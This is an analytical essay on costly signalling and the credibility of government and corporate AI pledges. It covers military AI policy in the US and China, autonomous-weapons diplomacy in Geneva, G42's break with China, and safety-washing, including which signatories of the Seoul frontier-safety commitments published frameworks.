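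A signal that costs sincere and insincere senders the same can still separate them if the sincere sender gains more from being believed. Suppose Norland can build a testing centre at a cost of 8. A sincere government expects to gain 10 from its partner's trust over many years. An insincere one expects only 5, because it thinks its partner will soon discover the deception. Only the sincere government builds. But if the sincere government expects 10 and the insincere one 20, no equal cost can separate them. Both would build at a cost below 10, only the insincere government would build at a cost between 10 and 20, and neither would build above 20. A partner that understood this would distrust the gesture, so neither government would make it.

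### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a message costly. It can sink costs by spending something at the outset that it cannot recover, whatever it does later, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noted that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs are future costs that the sender incurs whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight, and recovers part of the expense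 through lower losses if war comes.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, writing for the Georgetown research centre CSET, gave AI examples of all four in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Cost | When the sender pays | Cost if it keeps its word | AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | None | Public commitments to test models; votes in multilateral bodies |
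| Sunk | Now | Full | Testbeds and other test facilities; licensing and registration rules |
| Installment | Later, in any case | Full | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Part or none | Investment in more interpretable models; alternative design principles |

The third column matters most. A government bears the same sunk and installment costs whether it keeps its word or breaks it, so these costs distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones only if the sincere have more to gain. Tied hands and reducible costs fall mainly on governments that break their word.

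Some of the AI examples look like weaker signals than their labels suggest. A public commitment to test models ties a minister's hands only if someone will notice that the tests never happened and punish her for it. Otherwise it is cheap talk. Licensing rules cost companies more than they cost the government that announces them, and a later government can repeal them. A testbed is useful even to a reckless military, because it too wants weapons that work. Most of the spending on a testbed therefore buys something the state wanted anyway, and only the rest counts as a signal.

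Quek pointed out that a government can promise installment costs and then stop paying them. Norland may promise ten years of money for inspectors and stop after two, so it may need to tie its hands to make the promise believable. Most real signals combine types of cost in this way. In Quek's controlled experiments on how people judge the four types, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did not raise credibility when they were low but raised it sharply when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. These results are evidence about what persuades people, which can differ from what should persuade them. An expensive gesture may impress people even if an insincere government would have been willing to pay for it.

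### Power and changing governments

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest asked what the United States could do to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They feared that a rival expecting domination might start a war to prevent it. They claimed only that other governments may come to believe AI will make such domination possible, not that it will.

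They identified two difficulties. One, the "power shift" problem, is that the gain from cheating grows with the technology. Suppose that each side would lose 5 in a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 10 from dominating its rival while a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose also that the rival will attack unless the American government first spends some sum as a token of good will. A restrained government will spend up to 5 to avoid war. An aggressive one will spend up to 15, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sum large enough to put off the aggressive government also puts off the restrained one, so sunk costs cannot reveal which government is which. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

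Tied hands can still work in this model without revealing whether a government is restrained. If Washington's penalty for breaking the promise is more than 10, both kinds of government will make the promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. But if AI raises the prize from 10 to 100, a penalty of 15 is no longer enough to deter a breach. The penalty may also shrink, because a country that dominates the others has less reason to care what they think of it, and sums that look large today may be trivial for an economy that AI has transformed.

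Patell and Guest call the other difficulty "type shift". Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they hold more power. Even a rival that fully believes in the present government's restraint must allow for some probability, p, that the restraint will not last. In their model, the rival stays at peace only if p is no greater than the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated. If war costs the rival 5 and domination would cost it 50, it can tolerate at most a one-in-ten chance that Washington will abandon its restraint.

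Patell and Guest's most interesting remedy is for the United States to place a large number of AI chips under another country's control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. They admit that this lies far outside ordinary policy, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. They also think continuing diplomacy helps against type shift, because officials who repeat a reassurance every few months show that it still holds. They expect restraint to be hard to prove if rivals are certain both that domination is coming and that Washington wants it. Proving it would be considerably easier if rivals are unsure, which is closer to the present situation.

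Their paper concerns American restraint, and they leave other countries to future research, but the reasoning applies to any government and to safety statements more broadly. A country close to a breakthrough has more to gain from reassuring other countries than it did five years earlier, so the same reassuring statement, backed by the same penalty, is less credible from a country near the front of the field than from one far behind.

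### Audience costs without elections

Tying hands works only if someone will punish the leader for backing down. Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that voters punish leaders who threaten and then back down, and that democracies can therefore signal more credibly than dictatorships. Jessica Weeks disputed the claim about democracies in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). Many autocrats depend on a party or an officer corps that can remove them. Weeks argued that such a leader's threats can be credible if the elite can coordinate against him, dislikes his backing down, and is visible enough for foreigners to know that he is at risk. Weeks found that democracies did not signal significantly better than most autocracies. The main exceptions were personal dictatorships, in which the leader controls the people who might have deposed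 him.

Public protest in China can also make Beijing's signals more believable. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) compares two crises with the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing let angry crowds gather, which made concessions riskier and its anger more believable. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Beijing prevented protests, which left it room to settle.

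This research is mostly about threats, whereas an AI safety pledge is a promise of restraint. Nationalists who would be furious if Xi backed down over a warship would be unlikely to march because a laboratory skipped a safety test, and some would applaud if he broke a promise to Washington to slow AI development. The Party can also change its line without visible penalty. In December 2022 it dropped the zero-COVID policy within weeks, although Xi had tied the policy closely to his own name, and the official press changed its line too. Protests preceded the reversal, but the protesters wanted the policy to end.

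The American case is similar. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) reviewed the general evidence in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* and found support for the claim that audience costs exist, but less support for the claim that they are usually large enough to bind a government. Small audience costs also encourage bluffing, since a government that means to back down loses little by making the same threat as one that means to follow through.

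The type of regime therefore matters less for AI safety than whether anyone with power wants the promise kept. In China, the people most likely to want this are scientists and regulators who have staked their careers on AI safety, but they can do little to a leader who ignores them. American campaigners, courts and members of Congress can do more, and do it in public. Elections partly cancel this advantage, because a new president has no reason to feel embarrassed about breaking a predecessor's word.

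### G42's break with China

In the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, domestic audiences provide little of the pressure to keep promises. When G42, the Abu Dhabi company chaired by the national security adviser, wanted American chips, the penalty for breaking its promises had to come from outside the country.

G42 had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and had invested in Chinese firms including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In February the company said that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Microsoft's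 president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and the companies signed an assurance agreement they had developed with the US and UAE governments. Smith said that Microsoft could seek financial damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

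Replacing the Huawei equipment was a sunk cost for G42, and probably a large one, but it fails the separation test. A company that planned to pass American technology to China would also have had to replace the equipment to get that technology. It would have done so, because the chips are probably worth more than a billion dollars and G42's ambitions depend on many more.

The arbitration clause and the conditions on the chips are better evidence, since a company that cheats loses much more under them than one that complies. Future deliveries matter even more, because Washington can punish a leak by withholding the next shipment as long as G42 needs it. This leverage weakens as the stock of chips in Abu Dhabi grows, which is a small-scale version of the power-shift problem.

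Outsiders can check little of this. G42 and Microsoft announced the concessions themselves and have not published the full agreement. The export licence does not prove that American officials were convinced. The Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting Emirati investment, and in May 2025 MGX, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion deal. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Press reports in 2024 said that the fund holding the Chinese shares had passed to Lunate, another investment company within the sheikh's business network. If so, the shares stayed within his circle and the divestment cost little.

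In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that American agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached the Chinese military through Huawei. The alleged transfer took place before Xiao announced the break, so it is not evidence that G42 broke its later promise. But it is relevant to how likely a breach was from the start, and therefore to how strong a signal Washington should have asked for. The concessions also bound only the company. The Emirates kept Huawei equipment in their telephone networks, and their air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. G42's behaviour fits a firm that has sincerely changed sides, but it also fits a government that wants good relations with both powers and accepted American conditions only where it had to. G42's published safety framework, which was far easier to produce than the concessions, can't settle which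 explanation is right.

### Washington replaces its own rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". It also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review the directive every year.

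Biden's guidance prohibited several uses of AI. Among other things, it forbade agencies to take humans out of the actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. With the guidance gone, agencies are no longer under that order, but this doesn't mean that anybody intends to automate a launch. Congress had also put human control over nuclear decisions into a defence act in December 2024, as a statement of policy, and a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

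The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and kept it through Trump's first term. The Biden administration's revision, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision, the directive does not require a "human in the loop" to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. It defines autonomous weapons and sends most proposals to build one through a demanding review by senior officials, but it does not ban them. A foreign government that counted on human approval of every attack was therefore relying on a promise the Pentagon had never made.

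Observers disagreed about how much Trump had changed the rules. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, gave a milder account for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz had been responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive and had reason to defend the old rules, yet he found more continuity than change in the policy itself, particularly in the insistence that commanders remain accountable. He questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also found significant continuity on responsibility, but concluded that the annual review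 leaves Washington room to adjust its arrangements for human oversight.

The reversal seems to have done the president no political harm at home. He presented it as a benefit, blaming "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. This is an ordinary form of type shift that doesn't require superhuman AI. Suppose that before 2024 a rival saw a 50 per cent chance of a change of party, and a 50 per cent chance that a new president would then scrap his predecessor's AI rules. It would have put the probability of the rules falling at 25 per cent. If the rival raises the second figure to 80 per cent after watching this happen, the probability that the next set of rules will fall is 40 per cent. In the example from Patell and Guest's model, a nervous rival could tolerate at most 10 per cent.

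The reversal does not reduce the value of all earlier American statements equally. It does not show that Biden's officials were insincere in 2024, and their statements remain good evidence of what they then believed and ordered. But those statements were less reliable than they looked as forecasts beyond the next election, as were other texts that rest only on a president's will, including the non-binding Political Declaration on military AI that Washington launched in 2023. Biden's memorandum did outlast his presidency by more than sixteen months. Directive 3000.09 deserved more trust because it had already survived two changes of party. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but foreign governments can no longer expect the text to stay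 the same from one year to the next.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no revised directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to build the forces the directive will govern. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set deadlines for the new command exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. The revision could also change the directive's definitions. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If officials narrowed the term, they could send fewer weapons to senior review without changing the sentence about human judgment.

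Congress could make American statements harder to withdraw by writing them into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, although the senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author and a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wanted the revised weapons rules in law because codifying a commitment makes it credible. A law is harder to reverse because a president needs both houses to change it, but it works only if officials obey it. Horowitz warned of growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

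Sawada and colleagues suggest that a government can also use legislation to bind itself in advance to a rule that links a visible action to what it later learns, as the American DEFCON system links military readiness to the level of threat. Because the government fixes the rule before it knows what it will want to hide, even an action that is easy to take can be informative. Their model concerns deterrence. Applied to autonomous weapons, the idea might mean a law that requires the Pentagon to announce every waiver of senior review. A year without announcements would then give foreign readers some evidence that the Pentagon had granted no waivers, provided that it obeyed the law.

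Anthropic, a company rather than a state, visibly lost American government business over its position on AI weapons. It refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. As Nguyen recounts, the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. A company that had adopted the limits only for publicity would probably have given way, although Anthropic also sells its products on a reputation for caution and may have recovered part of the loss that way. Trump's memorandum then increased the potential cost for all suppliers by ordering an end to contracts over repeated limits of this kind. A supplier that still insists on limits therefore sends a stronger signal than before. But a costly signal is useful only if sincere senders still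 find it worth sending, and for many suppliers the cost may now exceed anything they could gain by being believed. Analysts should expect fewer such limits from American companies, and should not take their absence as proof that the companies never cared.

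## Pledges worded so that little would break them

A promise constrains a government only if others can tell when the government has broken it. A pledge is testable if an observer can name, in advance, some conduct that would breach it. Suppose Norland promises that its drones will never fire on a person unless an officer has approved that target. Norland would breach this pledge if one of its drones fired on someone no officer had approved. If Norland instead promises to "ensure appropriate human involvement" in drone strikes, it could claim to have kept its word even if an officer chose only the day and the district, and nobody could show otherwise.

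The test covers only a pledge's wording. Whether outsiders could catch Norland breaking the first promise in a remote valley depends on inspection and monitoring. A pledge can also pass the test and do little to reassure anyone. If Norland promised never to build a tank without brakes, a breach would be easy to recognize, but nobody would feel safer, because no army wants such a tank. So it also matters whether the government would ever be tempted to do what it has ruled out.

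### China's five features

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups, asked what the ban would cover. The delegation replied that China supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing or producing them. A country could therefore stockpile them and still comply.

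A few days earlier China had submitted a paper describing the weapons it had in mind. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted its five features:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
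- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Kania read the passage she quoted as requiring a weapon to have all five, though the passage does not state this outright. She concluded that a weapon with a shutdown switch, or with even limited human involvement, would fall outside the definition.

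China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the list and came closer to settling whether a weapon must have every feature on it. One paragraph says that the features of "unacceptable" weapons should include the five but not be limited to them, and the next proposes a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The two fit together awkwardly, because adding features would widen a ban that applied to weapons with any one of them but narrow a ban that required them all. Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022) reported that when Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality at the July 2022 session, the Chinese delegation answered that the features could not be singled out and must be taken together. A weapon must therefore have all the features to fall under the proposed ban, and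 the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) found no change in that position through the expert sessions of 2025.

Suppose Norland builds a drone that circles a battlefield for hours, recognises soldiers by their equipment and kills them without human approval. If its crew can switch it off and its software stays the same during the flight, it lacks three of the five features and escapes the ban. To breach the ban, Norland would have to build a weapon that it could not stop, that killed indiscriminately, and that changed in ways its makers had not foreseen. The ban would add almost nothing, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and a state would have little reason to want a weapon it could not stop.

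The paper's description of "acceptable" weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them at any time. An army might well be tempted to build a weapon that doesn't meet this requirement, such as a drone that keeps hunting after jamming cuts its radio link. But if the drone can tell soldiers from civilians and doesn't learn in flight, it isn't "unacceptable" either, so one of the most likely weapons of the next war falls into neither of China's two classes. The paper also leaves each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so building this drone would have no stated consequence.

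Chinese diplomats deny that their position is too narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who interviewed members of the delegation. The delegates said that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China cites as its model, banned them before armies had fielded them in any numbers. But that protocol defines the banned lasers by a single feature, that they are specifically designed to blind people permanently, and several armies had been working on such lasers.

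China supports a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", but has not promised to refrain from anything in the meantime. It uses the phrase, which dates to 2024 according to the Lieber Institute article, to mean after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can itself delay that agreement. No observer could identify a date when conditions had become ripe and China had failed to act.

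### American wording

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the March 2026 session in Geneva. The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). To show a breach of the American phrase, an observer would have to show that a commander acted carelessly or in bad faith, which depends mostly on what the commander was thinking. The Chinese features at least describe a machine, which an engineer with access could examine.

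The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgment, that fixed rules would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore such rules, and that no single level of control suits every weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming drones needs less supervision than a munition looking for targets in a city. That last point is sound, but it is a reason to write different standards for different kinds of weapon, not to leave them all unwritten.

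The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is not legally binding and consists of ten measures that states "should" take. It covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and released the final text that November. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Steene and Jenks (2023) explained it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene had helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon.

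| Measure | Conduct that would clearly breach it |
|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement these principles | Adopting none |
| B. "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Taking no steps; skipping the reviews alone would not be enough |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems "effectively and appropriately" | Fielding such a system without any senior oversight |
| D. "Proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | Taking no steps |
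| E. Relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" | Hard to name any |
| F. Methods and data that relevant defence staff can audit | Buying a system whose maker keeps its methods secret from the ministry |
| G. Trained users who understand a system's limits | Giving a system to untrained troops |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | Fielding a system without a stated purpose |
| I. "Appropriate and rigorous" testing throughout a system's life | Fielding an untested system |
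| J. "Appropriate safeguards", for example a way to deactivate a system | Having no safeguards |

An army can claim to comply with all ten measures by doing a little of each, though doing nothing would breach most of them. Six of the ten depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks give sensible reasons for many of the qualifiers. For instance, they write that states should "minimize" bias because nobody could eliminate it. They also make clear that paragraph F gives outsiders no right to conduct audits.

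The declaration's measures use "should", but a list at the end uses "will". Under that list, endorsing states will implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The promise to release information is the most useful clause for an outsider, because a government that endorsed the declaration in 2023 and has published nothing since would find it hard to argue that it had kept that promise.

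The February 2023 version also contained a sharper clause, on human control over every action critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, which the final text left out. The United States thus stopped asking the other endorsing states to affirm that policy. But it had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the omission didn't mean it had abandoned the policy itself.

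### Lima and Shenzhen

The nuclear question came up again when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

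A system that launched missiles without a human decision would plainly contradict the Lima sentence. Few leaders want to give a machine that power, though the Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation. The more likely danger is that a president could have only a few minutes to act on a warning, a target list and a recommendation that all came from AI. This would not contradict the Lima sentence, since a human would still make the decision. The 2022 promise went further, because it covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out.

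In the next sentence of the American record, the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". A government is unlikely to call its own weapons programme imprudent, and it is hard to think of conduct that would force it to.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, two years later, is wider and looser. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's name for advanced AI.

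The first half applies to every decision but requires only that humans be "involved", which an officer would satisfy by switching the system on in the morning. The second half rules something out, but only for "major" actions, and Bessent did not define the word. An AI-directed strike on an aircraft carrier would presumably count, but sinking a patrol boat might not, even though that could start a war. It is also unclear whether SI includes the modest software that steers a drone to its target. If it doesn't, the understanding excludes most of the autonomous weapons that armies are building.

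The two governments' records match less well than they did after Lima. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for human control of AI alongside safety coordination, but his call was not specifically military. If a Chinese official later denied any promise about weapons, the denial would contradict Bessent but not Xi's reported words. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but a similar sentence in a Chinese text would make his account considerably stronger.

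### The Geneva mandate

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the CCW's review conference ended in Geneva. More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and Russia objected. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised the Guardian's reporting. An AFP report published in the New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), described the same outcome as opening a path towards an international agreement.

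Both headlines are defensible because very few actions would break the mandate. A delegation could attend every meeting, reject every draft and still comply with the mandate to elaborate by consensus. If the seven countries had got their treaty talks, anyone could have checked after a year whether a treaty existed.

### Who signed, and who refused

Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a non-binding text. Singapore's RSIS (2026) counted more than 50 countries endorsing the 2023 text from The Hague and more than 60 endorsing the 2024 text from Seoul. The United States endorsed both, while China did not endorse the Seoul text. Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the Hague text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, another Reuters report, says China did not, whereas press reports in 2023 listed China among its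 supporters.

At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The list of signatories in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, France, Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

A signature on such a text is weak evidence about the signer's weapons. Ukraine and Turkey both make and use armed drones, and nothing in the 20 principles would obviously stop them. A refusal is more puzzling, because signing a text that hardly anything would breach should have almost no downside. A government that refuses must see some downside that the wording alone doesn't explain.

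The wording explains very little of the American refusal. The REAIM (2026) text opens with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians, and it calls for states to share information on their oversight only "where consistent with national security". The American government had changed since Seoul, and the new one disliked international AI rules in general, as Trump said again in Shenzhen. The refusal is good evidence of his administration's attitude to such rules, but much weaker evidence that it plans to remove humans from decisions about force. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy, was still stricter on American weapons designers than the A Coruña principles were.

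In September 2024, China refused to endorse the Seoul text, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed a narrower version of the idea, so the refusal could easily have misled observers about Beijing's position. Beijing may have objected to the wider wording, or preferred to make the concession directly to Washington to get more credit for it.

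Russia's refusals are easier to interpret because its diplomats explain them, and a government that refuses openly at least doesn't claim credit for restraint it hasn't promised. Russian diplomats told the 2022 session that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons need no special restrictions. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging work towards a binding agreement. Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained.

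### Is vagueness a sign of bad faith?

Many specialists suspect that governments choose loose wording to keep their options open. Kania argued in 2018 that strategic ambiguity would let China side rhetorically with supporters of a ban while it developed the weapons. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of official, military and academic writing in China, lists the strategic use of ambiguity as one of three principles behind the Chinese approach, but also finds that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds "many shades of grey" in China's idea of how humans and machines should share control. Acheson suspects the governments that want only voluntary measures, including the US government, of making autonomous weapons inevitable.

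A sincere government will often word a pledge vaguely, so vagueness alone doesn't show bad faith. A government that intends to keep its promises has good reason to be careful about what it promises, particularly if it expects its rival to cheat, whereas one that intends to cheat in secret can sign even the strictest text. Vague wording therefore suggests that a government wants freedom to act, which an honest government may want because it doesn't yet know what the technology will do.

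Supporters of loose agreements also argue that they keep rivals in the negotiations. The CCW includes the states that are building the most advanced autonomous weapons, and a stricter mandate for its talks in Geneva would have needed Russia's consent. A treaty among willing states might instead establish a standard, but it would bind none of the states whose weapons cause the most concern.

Loose texts may also build a norm that later becomes law. At the 2022 session, Switzerland said that voluntary measures can supplement binding rules but cannot replace them. The American delegation answered that states had developed the laws of war through non-binding texts before. It cited the Montreux Document on private military companies, a 2008 text that Switzerland itself had launched with the Red Cross. This example gives the American argument little support, because the Montreux Document has not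 yet become a treaty.

Later texts on military AI mostly contain fewer clauses that a state could break, whereas they should contain more if governments were using vague texts as a first step. In 2022 China encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, but its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW after that November's annual meeting, does not mention the five features and says that military AI should "strive to minimize collateral casualties". The CCW has not banned a weapon since 1995. Steene and Jenks called the Political Declaration "only a first step", and the endorsing states did set up working groups in 2024, but in 2026 the United States, which had launched the declaration, would not sign the A Coruña text.

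The best evidence for the norm-building view is the sequence from Lima to Shenzhen. Trump had withdrawn Biden's guidance on military AI, yet his Treasury Secretary returned from China and reported a broader understanding with the same counterpart on much the same theme. The norm may have survived a change of government, or two leaders may have agreed on wording that required neither to give anything up.

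Governments can abandon precise promises, but not as quietly as vague ones. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines obliges its members never to use them under any circumstances. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing Russia, decided they might need mines, and had to announce their withdrawal, give reasons and wait six months. If they had promised only to use mines responsibly, they could have laid them without telling anyone.

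## Safety-washing: pledges and disclosures compared with practice

A state that makes a vague pledge can neglect it without anyone proving a breach, and still keep the reputation the pledge earned. This is one kind of safety-washing, the use of safety language, pledges or tests to look safer than one's practice warrants. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake but did little else to protect it. In 2022 Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in a post on the forum LessWrong.

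Richard Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models on tests that researchers present as safety benchmarks, and found that scores on many of them rose with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety. The broader sense of the word also covers promises a company doesn't keep and results it doesn't publish.

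A company can safety-wash by signing a pledge and ignoring it, by publishing its good results and withholding the rest, by reporting a test that doesn't measure the danger people fear, or by writing a framework so loose that hardly any conduct would breach it. Each leaves a gap between what the company says and what it does, which outsiders can sometimes measure. A firm with few safety staff and a tight deadline could produce such a gap by accident, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

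Most of the evidence concerns companies, which publish far more about their models than governments do. But governments organized the pledge signings and took credit for them, so a company's broken pledge also reflects on the state that announced it.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to decide when a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable, to explain how they would stay below that level, and to hold a model back if they could not. They also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out by the Paris summit of February 2025, which is easy to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total had reached 20 by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

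METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list below is from December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

| Framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Partial | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its own devices) |
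| None | 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (China); Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates); Inflection (United States); Mistral (France) |

At least two of the six frameworks were still missing in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

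All three Chinese signatories are among the six without a framework, but three companies are too few to draw a conclusion about China, and the other three come from three different countries. Some of the six also have innocent explanations. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI stopped training very large models around the time of the deadline, so a framework would have had little to cover at either company.

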